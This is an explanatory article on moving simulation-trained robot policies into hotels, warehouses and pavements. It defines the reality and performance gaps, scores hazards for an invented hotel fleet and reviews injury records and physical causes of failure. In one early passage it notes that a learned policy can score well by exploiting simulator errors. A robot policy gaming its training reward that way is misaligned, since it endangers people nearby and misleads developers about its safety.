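# Moving robots from simulation to work among people in warehouses, deliveries and hotels: why trained behaviour fails and how safety can be shown

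## Simulation-trained robots and the places they work

Sim-to-real transfer means running a control program on a real robot after training it wholly or partly in a computer simulation. Researchers have used it for racing drones, four-legged robots and robot arms, and companies now use it for machines that carry crates in warehouses. Some behaviour that works in simulation fails on the physical machine. A failure that may damage a gripper in a laboratory can break a guest's wrist in a hotel corridor. Anyone who wants to put a robot there therefore needs a way to show beforehand that it is safe enough, and good results in simulation are not sufficient evidence.

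### Policies and simulators

Engineers call the learned program a *policy*. Many times a second, it turns sensor readings, such as joint angles and body tilt, into motor commands. Policies are usually neural networks trained in one of two ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations, often from a person steering the robot by remote control. In reinforcement learning, the network's behaviour is close to random at first, a scoring rule (the *reward*) rates each outcome, and the training software adjusts the network to favour behaviour that scored well.

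An *embodied AI agent* is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body. It may contain one or more policies, along with a good deal of ordinary software. Developers build many of the newer agents around a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction ("bring two towels to room 412") and outputs robot movements. Unlike a walking policy, which does one job, such a model has as many possible jobs as there are instructions. This makes it attractive for a hotel but hard to test, since nobody can list everything to try. The roboticist Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot models to follow the path of the language models behind chatbots, with imitation on a very large scale first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. If this forecast holds, more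 of what robots do around people will come from training in simulation than today.

A *simulator* is a program that computes, in small steps of time, how the robot and the things around it would move and what the robot's sensors would register. Much of its appeal is that it can produce training experience quickly. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes how the company trained a walking controller entirely in simulation. It simulated thousands of robots in parallel, each with different physical parameters, and exposed them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. This produced years of experience in a few hours. Four thousand robots simulated at real-time speed would together accumulate a year of experience in a little over two hours.

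Cost and safety both favour training in simulation. Reinforcement learning works through failure, and ten thousand falls on real hardware would wreck many robots and might injure someone. A simulated fall uses only a little electricity. Developers can also restart a simulation repeatedly from exactly the same position, which makes comparisons between policies fair. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that real robots never repeat a run exactly.

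The same survey warns that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator, and that running it on a real machine can then endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues start from a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment the robot and its surroundings are in some state *s*. The robot takes an action *a*, the transition dynamics *T* determine the next state, and a reward scores the step. The policy, written π, chooses actions without direct access to the state. It relies on a belief about the state, built up from past actions and from readings by cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors. An observation model *O* describes how those readings depend on the state. The real world has its own *T* and *O*, and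 a simulator approximates both.

The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. Motors, system design and the behaviour of people all add to it, but its main parts are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

Here D is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and E averages over the states and actions that occur in the real world. The formula compares where the simulated and real robots end up when they start in the same state and receive the same command. It also compares their sensor readings, but not their task scores.

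The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy. Let J be that policy's expected return, meaning the rewards it collects over a run, with later rewards counting for less, averaged over many runs. Then

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

If we ignore the discount on later rewards and set the reward to 1 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise, J is the success rate. A policy that completes 96% of simulated deliveries and 89% of real ones has a performance gap of 0.07.

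The performance gap can be small while the reality gap is large. Suppose the simulated corridor has a hard floor and the real one has thick carpet. At every step, the same wheel command moves the real robot a different distance than the simulated one, so G_dyn is large. A policy that keeps checking the robot's position and correcting it will still bring the robot to the right door, a second or two late. Aljalbout and colleagues make the general point that a simulation can't copy real dynamics and sensing exactly, and doesn't need to if the policy is robust to the differences. The performance gap can also be large while the reality gap is small. Suppose the simulation is accurate except for the grip of the rubber pads on the robot's fingers. Averaged over a day's driving, the reality gap is tiny, but the robot drops every wet bottle it picks up.

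The performance gap is less useful for judging safety than its name suggests. A robot that never moves, in simulation or in reality, has a gap of zero. J also measures only what the reward includes. A *trial* is one attempt at a task, real or simulated, with a record of its outcome. In a made-up example, a policy completes 95 of 100 trials in simulation and 95 of 100 in a real hotel, but it passes within 30 cm of a guest in 1 of the simulated trials and 12 of the real ones. If the reward leaves out passing distance, the performance gap is zero. The *violation rate* is the share of trials in which the robot breaks a stated safety rule, whether or not it completes the task. If the rule is to stay at least 30 cm from guests, this rate rises from 1% to 12%. Measuring it requires writing the rule down and counting breaches separately from the reward.

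### Warehouses, pavements and hotels

How serious a breach is depends on who is nearby, and this varies greatly between the places where these robots work.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, puts shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%, in its *Press Releases* (2026). Transport and logistics machines made up 117,500 of those, or 47%, according to the full release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers. IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's, so they are useful only as a rough guide to scale. They also count robots sold and don't measure hours worked or people hurt.

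**Warehouses.** Nearly everyone near a warehouse robot is an employee. The employer can train them, paint lanes on the floor, fence off a machine and decide who comes in. Most of the robots are mobile machines that carry and handle goods. IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom*, which covers sales in 2024, names indoor transport away from the public as the most important use in the logistics class. Warehouses are also starting to use robots that handle varied objects. Popa (2026), in *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*, reports that two-armed robots from Sereact now sort returned clothes for the online retailer Zalando in Germany and Poland. Sereact's chief executive calls returns "the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics".

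Humanoids do little of the work, despite getting much of the attention. IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) for 2025, or one for every seventeen transport and logistics robots. Among the best documented is Digit, a two-legged robot from the US company Agility. At the logistics company GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and sets them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) gives GXO's tally of more than 100,000 totes there, and also cites 65,000 reported hours of robot operation. Agility's business is still small. According to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026), the company had revenue of $1.8 million and an operating loss of close to $140 million in 2025, and its orders for the next generation of robots, worth more than $300 million,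 are conditional.

GXO also has a conditional plan with a second maker, Apptronik, to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the companies will first run trials in live warehouses, beginning in 2027, on picking, moving cases and totes, packing and sorting. A first deployment in North America would follow late that year. Further deployment depends on whether the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.

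A two-legged robot is *dynamically stable*, which means that it stays upright only while its motors keep balancing it. Cutting the power makes it fall, a problem that a wheeled cart does not have. Agility designed its next model, Digit 5, to work without a safety cage and expects to ship it in 2027, as Koetsier reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026). The same report describes a pendant with which a human manager can halt a robot at once, and equipment that would help Digit detect people its own sensors cannot. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes the unveiling as a milestone for the industry. This suggests that in late 2026 humanoids are only starting to be offered for work close to people, even trained warehouse staff, who are among the easiest people for a robot to work around.

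**Pavements.** People on a pavement have not been trained to deal with robots or agreed to share the space with them. They include toddlers, cyclists, dog owners, wheelchair users and people looking at their phones. The usual delivery robot is a small wheeled box with a locked lid. Starship Technologies, one of the larger operators, has 1,200 of them and used to offer deliveries at more than 60 college campuses. King (2026) reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that the company will redeploy the fleet to cities. In Britain, the food-delivery company Deliveroo plans its first robot deliveries in five cities but says human riders will still handle most orders, according to TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon*.

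Starship's move from campuses to cities shows why a robot's record in one place does not simply carry over to another. Unlike city crowds, campus crowds are mostly young adults who meet the same robots every day. The hardware may be identical, but the *operating domain* has changed, which is the set of places, people, speeds, loads and conditions for which somebody has declared the robot fit.

Robots in hotels and restaurants carry trays, towels and parcels, guide visitors, or clean. They work indoors, on known floors, among people who can't be trained and may be unable to pay attention. Some guests are tired or drunk, and children treat the robot as a toy. At night the only member of staff may be a receptionist two floors away, so help may be slow to arrive if the robot traps a person or their luggage in a lift door.

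IFR ranks hospitality second among professional uses of robots in 2025, but its release gives no unit count. The 2024 count was more than 42,000, down 11%. Most hospitality robots serve as mobile guides, information points or telepresence machines, so the number that carry things to guests must be well below the total. Robots with an arm, which can reach towards a person as well as drive into one, would be a smaller group still.

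### What comes from simulation and what does not

Commercial robots rarely run on a single learned program. Developers most openly credit simulation for a robot's balance, walking and coordinated limb movement. Figure, for example, says its controller transferred from simulation to the real robot without further tuning. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes Agility training Digit's whole-body control in NVIDIA's simulators, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, and deploying the robot with GXO and the industrial manufacturer Schaeffler. NVIDIA sells into this market, so its page is good evidence that Agility uses these tools but poor evidence of how well they work.

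The learned controller works alongside other software. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Agility's fleet system, Arc, supports mapping a building and defining workflows, and it coordinates the handover of totes from the mobile robots to Digit and on to the conveyor. Conventional programming can do all of this, and in most warehouses it has done so for years. A person may also control some of the robot's behaviour. IFR notes that current humanoid applications often require teleoperation, in which a human operator steers the robot from a distance, so success counts from such a robot measure the operator's performance as well as the policy's.

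Makers rarely publish a full account of which robot behaviours are learned and which are programmed. Robotics & Automation News calls Apptronik an "AI-powered robotics company", which could describe a maker of robots with one learned grasping routine or of robots controlled entirely by a vision-language-action model. The split is just as unclear in wheeled delivery and serving robots, where a learned program may steer the robot around people or only label what the cameras pick up. A hotel or warehouse manager has to ask, because the evidence to demand depends on the answer. An engineer can check a programmed rule such as "stop if the scanner detects anything within 40 cm" by reading it, but nobody can check a neural network that way, so the case for the network rests on trials and on protection that works even when the network is wrong.

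### An invented hotel fleet

To keep the later calculations concrete, they all use one example, which is invented. A hotel group runs 20 wheeled robots that deliver items to rooms. Each weighs 60 kg, has one arm and drives at up to 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace. Policies trained in simulation move the arm and steer the robot around people, while conventional software holds the map, assigns the jobs and calls the lift. Each robot works 10 hours a day, every day of the year:

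20 robots × 10 hours × 365 days = 73,000 robot-hours a year

Even this modest fleet would pass the 65,000 hours in Agility's reported record in under eleven months, and it would be working around guests in corridors instead of warehouse staff. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would take almost three years to appear on a single robot. A developer with one prototype could easily never see it, but it would occur about seven times a year across the fleet.

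## Listing the hazards and ranking the failures for each workplace

Most faults in a hotel delivery robot only delay a delivery. A hazard analysis identifies the faults that can injure people and ranks them, so that the developer tests and guards against the worst ones first. The analyst describes the operating domain, lists the ways people could get hurt in it and scores each one. The ranking depends heavily on the workplace, so a fault near the top in a hotel may be much lower in a warehouse.

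### How the analysis works

The description of the operating domain must be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a given corridor, guest or load falls inside it. For the invented hotel fleet, it might specify carpeted guest corridors, the lobby and two lifts; speeds up to 1.0 m/s; loads of towels, trays and bottles; and guests of any age, including wheelchair users, people who have been drinking and people who have fallen to the floor. An analyst could make the robot's job look easier by writing "adult guests", but the description would then omit children the robot will still meet in the hotel.

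The analyst lists hazards by starting from injuries and working back to causes. A 60 kg robot can hit someone, roll over a foot, trap a finger, drop a bottle, tip over on a ramp, trip a guest by standing still in a dark corridor, or block an escape route during a fire. Starting from components ("what if the camera fails?") tends to miss injuries that happen while every component is working. The list should also cover people who did not order a delivery, such as a cleaner kneeling at a door or a technician who comes to free a stuck robot.

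For robots that move goods among people, a sensible first list has six failures, from most to least worrying:

1. The robot fails to detect a person or to predict where they will go, especially a child, a wheelchair user or someone on the floor.
2. The robot or its load falls.
3. The robot's arm hits or traps someone.
4. The robot freezes in a crossing, a lift or an escape route.
5. The robot does the wrong task.
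6. One software fault repeats across a whole fleet.

This order is only engineering judgement, and the accident record below changes it.

Scoring needs scales. Published methods often grade severity finely. The one in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* starts at 1 for a contact that merely startles, reaches 4 for cuts and bruises that need treatment and 5 to 6 for deep cuts or crushing without lasting effects, and puts fractures higher still. A coarser set is enough for a first ranking, and the scales here are illustrative:

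| Score | Severity (S): worst injury to expect | Exposure (E): how often the fleet puts someone in harm's way | Avoidance (A): who could get clear in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fright or a scrape | Less than monthly | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | An injury that needs treatment and heals in weeks | At least monthly | Most healthy adults |
| 3 | A broken bone or a long absence from work | At least daily | Few people or nobody |
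| 4 | Permanent harm or death | At least hourly | (not used) |

The risk score is the product,

R = S × E × A

which runs from 1 to 48. The numbers are ranks, so a hazard that scores 36 is not three times as dangerous as one that scores 12.

R leaves out how often the robot makes the mistake, because nobody knows that before testing. It rates how bad the failure would be, assuming the robot fails when the situation comes up. Once real trials have produced a violation rate for a hazard, the analyst can include that rate.

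The fourth judgement is whether a simulator would reveal the hazard, and the possible answers are "yes", "only if somebody scripts the situation" and "no". The answer is left out of the multiplied score because it doesn't affect how badly a guest gets hurt, but it determines where the evidence has to come from. If the answer is "no", even ten thousand clean runs in simulation don't show that the hazard is absent, and the developer has to look for it in real workplaces.

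### Injuries around warehouse robots

Official injury data come mostly from robot arms bolted to factory floors. The largest published set is from Ohio. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state insurer's claims for words such as "robot" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart or forklift), and three reviewers read each accident description. Of the 1,076 claims they kept, 87% involved fixed robots and only 64 (5.9%) involved mobile robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 accidents to robot operators in South Korea, 355 of them in manufacturing.

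In 85% of the Ohio injury claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. The other 159 claims accounted for 91% of the cost. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the claims, and overexertion caused another 21%. Slips, trips and falls accounted for only 11% of the claims but 30% of the cost, which is a reason to take seriously the risk of robots stopping or leaving objects where people walk.

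American employers must tell the federal safety regulator, OSHA, when a worker is hospitalised or loses an eye or part of a limb in an accident. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 (30%) of the accidents, injuring 27 people, mainly with fractures of the legs and feet. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

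The gap between 5.9% and 30% probably has several causes. Mobile robots were rarer in 2001 than in 2022. The OSHA reports also leave out the bruises that are common in the Ohio claims. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, which keeps their claims out of the state's data. Suresh and colleagues found only four claims in twenty years from transport, warehousing and utilities combined, so their data can hardly represent large warehouses that use robots.

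A hazard list built around normal operation would have missed these three accidents, which all happened while someone was servicing or checking a machine. In June 2021 a worker was repairing one AGV when a second drove up and broke his leg with its forks, according to the OSHA record in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. An Ohio worker reached under an AGV for a safety switch, and the wheel rolled over his hand. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces the account of a 63-year-old worker who in 2018 adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, watched two cycles from inside and stepped into one robot's space during the third. The arm drove his head onto a metal fixture and killed him.

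None of these descriptions suggests that the machine used a learned policy. An arm that repeats a programmed cycle does not need to detect people, and the arm in the fatal case was following its program. These cases show the harm a strong arm or a loaded vehicle can do, but they are poor evidence of how often a neural network will misjudge where a person is.

Workers in robotised warehouses can also be injured without a robot touching them. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024), in *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, associate warehouse robotics with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), the study compared Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses and classed an injury as severe if the worker missed work. Robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, which helps explain the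 drop in severe injuries. But workers at the robotic sites described far more repetition and targets that were in some cases two to three times as high, and the researchers attribute at least part of the rise in sprains and strains to the faster pace.

Amazon and its critics disagree about whether its robotic sites are safer. Amazon says that in 2022 these sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and lost-time injuries than its other sites, by 15% and 18% according to Retail Brew (2023). The Strategic Organizing Center, which is backed by trade unions, calculated that in 2019 the robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, over 54% more than the others, as OnLabor reports. The years differ, and the definitions may too. Burtch and colleagues class a sprain that leads to light duty as non-severe. Counting such sprains as serious would make robotic sites look worse even if the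 injuries were the same. The study by Burtch and colleagues is the most useful of the three because it separates severe from non-severe injuries and neither side wrote it. Its lesson is that a hazard analysis should include the pace a robot sets for the people around it, even though no test of the robot will identify that pace as a failure.

### Collisions and blockages on pavements

Nobody compiles official injury data for delivery robots the way insurers and OSHA do for factories. The available records are news reports, lawsuits, police files and company statements, and they overrepresent events that somebody filmed.

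The most serious recent case injured passengers on a bus. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus braked hard and hit the robot. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed dim evening light, a lit billboard behind the traffic light, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026) reports that he also said a light sensor had not worked properly.

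This is the company's own account, given within days, before the police had established what happened. It describes a failure of perception but leaves open whether such a robot uses a learned program to read the signals, though it may well do so. What the robot did next is also disputed. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for the Estonian public broadcaster that it left before the police arrived. Starship replied, in The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, that telemetry shows the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and waiting there for several minutes. The company has since routed its robots away from the junction.

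On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot went through the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a Coco Robotics robot hit the glass of another shelter there. Nobody was hurt. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says that three sensors failed at the same moment, although the design relies on each to catch what the others miss. That protection is weaker when one condition can defeat all the sensors together. If each sensor misses a pane once in a thousand passes and the misses are unrelated, all three miss it once in a billion. If the misses share a cause, such as clean glass under a grey sky, all three miss it close to once in a thousand passes.

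Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says in the same article that winter dirt makes shelter glass easy to detect, but a rainstorm can wash it clear. He says neither developers nor simulators have modelled such cases yet. A robot could therefore pass the same shelter safely all winter and hit it in spring.

Coco's robot also had trouble detecting the glass in muted light, but the company says it crashed because a remote operator chose to steer round a post by going through the shelter. Coco called this operator judgement and retrained its operators. If this is right, it would be a mistake to blame the policy for the collision.

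Some people also say that delivery robots have hit them. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman who worked as a parking attendant at Arizona State University has sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in the autumn of 2023. 404 Media found police records of a Starship robot hitting a person, very likely in the same incident, after which the company offered its insurance details and promo codes for the delivery service. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also describes a New Jersey cyclist who says that a robot struck him and that he plans to sue Uber and the robot's maker. The cause of each alleged collision is unknown.

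*AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, needs even more caution. It lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, along with blocked pavements. Software wrote the summary, and the explanation beneath it is about humanoid robots that had not hurt anyone. The entry is a lead to follow up and should not count as a confirmed injury.

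The remaining failures involve robots that stop in the wrong place. On 15 January 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database, 2026), a Coco robot in Miami stopped on a railway line and a passenger train destroyed it. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) attributes this to a hardware failure and records no injuries. In Chicago, at the end of August, several Coco robots leaving their station changed route at the same moment and blocked a pavement. The company called it a deployment error, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A cluster like this can block a wheelchair user's way even if no individual robot malfunctions.

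None of the companies attributed its incident to a policy trained in simulation. They cited sensors, lighting, operators, hardware and deployment, and a company has little reason to disclose more while lawyers and police are involved.

None of this gives an injury rate, which requires a count of injuries and a count of hours or miles for the same robots over the same period. Starship advertises more than ten million deliveries, but a delivery may take five minutes or fifty, so the total doesn't show how long the robots operated. Coco claims more than a million miles and says the shelter crash was the first incident "of this kind", which excludes its robot on the railway line two months earlier. The two companies have about 100 robots working in Chicago, which opened a complaints category for them in December 2025. Dividing complaints by the number of robots would still not give an injury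 rate, because the robots' hours are missing.

### Hotels, restaurants and humanoids

The injury record for hotels and restaurants is unknown, so we can't assume it is clean. The Ohio data come closest to covering them. Suresh and colleagues counted 158 claims in services, a sector that includes hotels and restaurants, but 114 came from temporary-work agencies, whose staff mostly worked in factories. That leaves 44 claims over twenty years for all other service businesses in the sample combined. The data also stop in 2020 and cover only workers. An injured guest would claim against the hotel's liability insurance, and those files are private.

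Even when a robot injury is reported to an official, it is difficult to find later. Investigators in Washington State search the state's records for keywords, which would miss an accident that a hotel receptionist had recorded only as "guest tripped over trolley". CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says that a standard classification would help to identify robot injuries.

Humanoids are newer still. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, most of them about physical safety. Its themes include avoiding collisions, yielding on contact and coping with hardware failures and falls. Engineers evidently expect these robots to fall, but the review covers methods, so a hotel cannot learn from it how many have fallen on someone. The 65,000 working hours reported for Agility's Digit could be used to calculate an incident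 rate if falls, contacts and near misses were counted over the same hours. Because a fall inside a fence endangers nobody, the count would also need to note how many people were within reach.

### How the record changes the ranking

Failure to detect or predict a person still ranks first, but this entry should be widened to cover anything the robot must perceive to keep people safe, including signals, vehicles and transparent surfaces. In Tallinn the robot misread a signal, and in Chicago two robots had trouble with glass that could have had somebody behind it.

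Arm contact moves up from third to second because of the amputations and the death. These cases involved industrial arms, so the higher ranking applies fully only where the robot's arm is strong enough to lift crates.

Freezing moves up from fourth to third and should be defined more broadly, as being in the way at the wrong moment. The robot on the railway line had stopped, while the one in Tallinn was moving when it should have waited, but both were in the path of a much heavier vehicle. The broader definition also includes robots that block pavements.

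Injuries to people who repair, clean, clear or rescue robots are missing from the first list and should be added in fourth place. In the Ohio data, machinery mechanics filed 56 claims and cleaners filed 22, and in 202 claims the robot had no power at the time. If robots often get stuck, staff will go into lift doorways and onto roads to fetch them.

For wheeled robots, a fall of the robot or its load moves from second to fifth in the ranking, since the cases above contain no clear example. For two-legged robots, which fall when they lose power, this hazard should stay second until someone has counted how often it happens. So few of them have worked near the public that a lack of recorded falls is weak evidence of safety. Doing the wrong task ranks last because it is mostly a nuisance, with exceptions such as delivering medicine to the wrong room.

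The repeated software fault does not belong on the list, because it multiplies every other entry. It can also make failures coincide. Suppose the hotel's navigation policy halts a robot whenever it meets a scene unlike those in its training. If a fire alarm fills the corridors with hurrying people, every robot on a guest floor may halt at once, whereas twenty independent breakdowns on the same evening are practically impossible.

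Any warehouse analysis should list the pace of work separately. It may cause more injuries than any of the ranked failures, but the remedy is to change staffing and targets, which the robot's developer doesn't control.

### Scoring the hotel fleet

The first of three example hazards for the 20 hotel robots is a robot driving into a person it has not detected. A 60 kg robot moving at 1.0 m/s carries 30 joules, about as much as a 3 kg weight dropped from one metre. That is enough to knock over a toddler or an unsteady adult, and broken bones are plausible, so S = 3. With 20 robots at work, a child, a wheelchair user or a kneeling cleaner is near one of them practically every hour, so E = 4. These people are also the least able to jump aside, so A = 3, which gives R = 36.

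The second hazard is the arm hitting or trapping a guest at the door. The arm only has to lift towels and bottles, so the worst likely injury is a bruise or a cut finger, and S = 2. If each robot makes three deliveries an hour, the fleet makes 600 handovers a day, so E = 4. The guest is awake and watching but within the robot arm's reach, so A = 2, which gives R = 16.

The third is a robot stopped in an escape route. In a fire this could kill someone, so S = 4. Evacuations are rare, so E = 1. A fit adult can climb past a stalled robot in a narrow corridor, but a wheelchair user cannot, so A = 3 and R = 12.

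The other two workplaces use different machines. The warehouse robot has an arm that can lift full crates, and the pavement robot has no arm.

| Hazard | Hotel | Warehouse | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into an undetected person | 3 × 4 × 3 = **36** | 3 × 3 × 2 = **18** | 3 × 4 × 3 = **36** |
| Arm hits or traps someone | 2 × 4 × 2 = **16** | 4 × 3 × 2 = **24** | no arm |
| In the way at the wrong moment | 4 × 1 × 3 = **12** | 4 × 1 × 1 = **4** | 4 × 4 × 3 = **48** |

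In the warehouse, the arm ranks first because it can maim and staff reach into its space every day to clear jams. The score for undetected people is lower because the workers are trained adults and the lanes are marked, but it is above the minimum because a worker bent over one vehicle may not see the next. Evacuation is less of a concern because the aisles are wide and staff have practised leaving.

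On the pavement, being in the way moves from last to first in the ranking. A delivery robot crosses roads all day, and if it enters one at the wrong moment, the people at risk may be standing passengers on a bus who can't see it. They can do nothing to avoid the harm, so A = 3.

An analyst should change each score by one point and check whether the order changes. In the hotel, the undetected person stays first whichever single score changes. But if alarms empty the building every month, E for the blocked escape route rises to 2 and its total to 24, which moves it from third to second, above the arm. The warehouse order reverses if few workers could dodge an approaching vehicle (A = 3, total 27). The pavement order reverses if most people could avoid the consequences of a badly timed crossing (A = 2, total 32). Because the order in those two workplaces can depend on one person's opinion about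 reaction times, it would be unwise to neglect the second hazard in either.

A simulator can't be relied on to reveal the hotel's failures. It will show the robot failing to detect a small child only if somebody has included small children who crawl and sit as well as walk. It can show the arm entering a guest's space, but it is less reliable on how hard the arm presses, for reasons covered under the causes of the reality gap. It will show the robot halting during an alarm if somebody scripts the alarm and the crowd. It will show a motor controller failing in a lift doorway only if somebody simulates that fault.

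## Finding out why a policy that works in simulation fails on the robot

The hazard ranking determines which failures to address first, but preventing a failure requires knowing its cause. Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to many differences between simulators and real robots, and they give a typical symptom for most of them, but the symptoms overlap. A hotel robot may drop a bottle because the glass is wetter than in training, because a finger motor closes late, or because the camera system locates the bottle a centimetre too far left. An engineer who guesses wrong can spend weeks improving a part of the simulator that was already good enough.

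### Contact and friction

Exact contact physics would make a simulator too slow, so most simulators approximate it. They treat objects as rigid, model contact at a few points, and use a simplified friction law. In reality, materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a contact can switch between sticking and slipping.

A wet floor shows what this does to a moving robot. The shortest distance in which wheels can stop it is

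d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose μ is 0.6 on dry lobby tiles and 0.15 once guests have come in from the rain. At 1.0 m/s the hotel robot needs about 9 cm to stop on dry tiles and 34 cm on wet ones. A policy trained only on dry tiles, aiming to stop 30 cm from a guest, starts braking at 39 cm and stops about 5 cm away. In the logs, the wheel sensors show the wheels at rest while the laser scanner shows the walls still sliding past.

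Another failure is that soft or shifting loads slip in the gripper. A bag of towels sags when the arm lifts it, so it slips out of a grip that holds a rigid box in simulation. In a warehouse, a half-full tote can slide as its contents move. The engineer would see the fingers close further than they do in simulation, or the load on the wrist change mid-move.

Even a good physics model fails if one of its numbers is wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested the same policies on a low-cost robot arm and in its *digital twin*, a simulation built to copy a particular robot and place. One policy put a single object into a plastic bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials but only 3 of 9 real ones. A trial fails if the bin moves more than half an inch, and the real bin is much lighter than the simulated one, so a nudge that is harmless in simulation can push the real bin too far. Hickok blames the bin's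 weight for most of the poor real results on these tasks. This is plausible, but the simulation also shrank many of the larger objects to 70–90% of their real size, which may have contributed. Rerunning the simulation with a lighter bin would test the explanation.

### Motors, batteries and wear

In most simulators, a motor produces the commanded torque, or turning force, immediately and exactly. A real motor takes time to respond, its gears have play, and a very small command may not move it at all. As a result, the robot's arm lags and overshoots, or jitters when moving slowly. Plotting the commanded and measured positions against the same clock shows the lag.

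Simulators rarely include the battery. The largest torque a motor can deliver falls with the battery's voltage, which drops as the battery empties and drops further whenever the motors draw a heavy current. If the hotel robot's battery supplies 25 V in the morning and 21 V under load at the end of a shift, its motors lose 16% of their peak torque. A robot that rolled easily over the lift threshold in the morning may stall on it in the evening. Plotting failures against battery voltage reveals this cause, but a team that tests only freshly charged robots will miss it.

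Aljalbout and colleagues describe several less obvious causes that an engineer can recognise in a similar way:

| In the simulator | On the robot | What goes wrong | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms and joints are perfectly stiff | They bend and vibrate under load | The gripper arrives low or shaking | The error grows with the weight carried |
| Parts never age or heat up | Gears loosen and motors warm | Performance drifts, new vibrations appear | An old robot fails where a new one with the same software succeeds |
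| Commands reach the motor unchanged | The maker's firmware smooths and limits them | The robot moves differently than commanded | Sharp commands always come out rounded or capped |
| The policy runs at a fixed rate | The onboard computer runs late or at another rate | Movement becomes unstable | Time stamps show uneven gaps |
| Motion advances in small time steps | Motion is continuous | Small calculation errors accumulate over long tasks | Halving the time step changes the simulated result |

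### Cameras, depth sensors and laser scanners

A simulator typically computes a laser scan by tracing straight rays from the sensor and recording the distance to the nearest surface, perhaps with a little random noise. Many surfaces in hotels don't fit this model. Much of the laser's light passes through a clean glass door, so the scanner measures the distance to the wall behind it. A mirror in a lift reflects the beam back into the room, so the scan shows a second lift where there is only a wall. Black clothing and dark polished furniture return so little light that the reading may be missing.

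The policy then responds sensibly to false sensor data. It drives the robot at the glass, brakes for the robot's own reflection, or treats a missing reading as open space when a guest in a black suit is standing there. The engineer can find these errors by drawing the recorded scan over the floor plan, where they appear as points beyond a glass door, rooms that do not exist and person-shaped holes.

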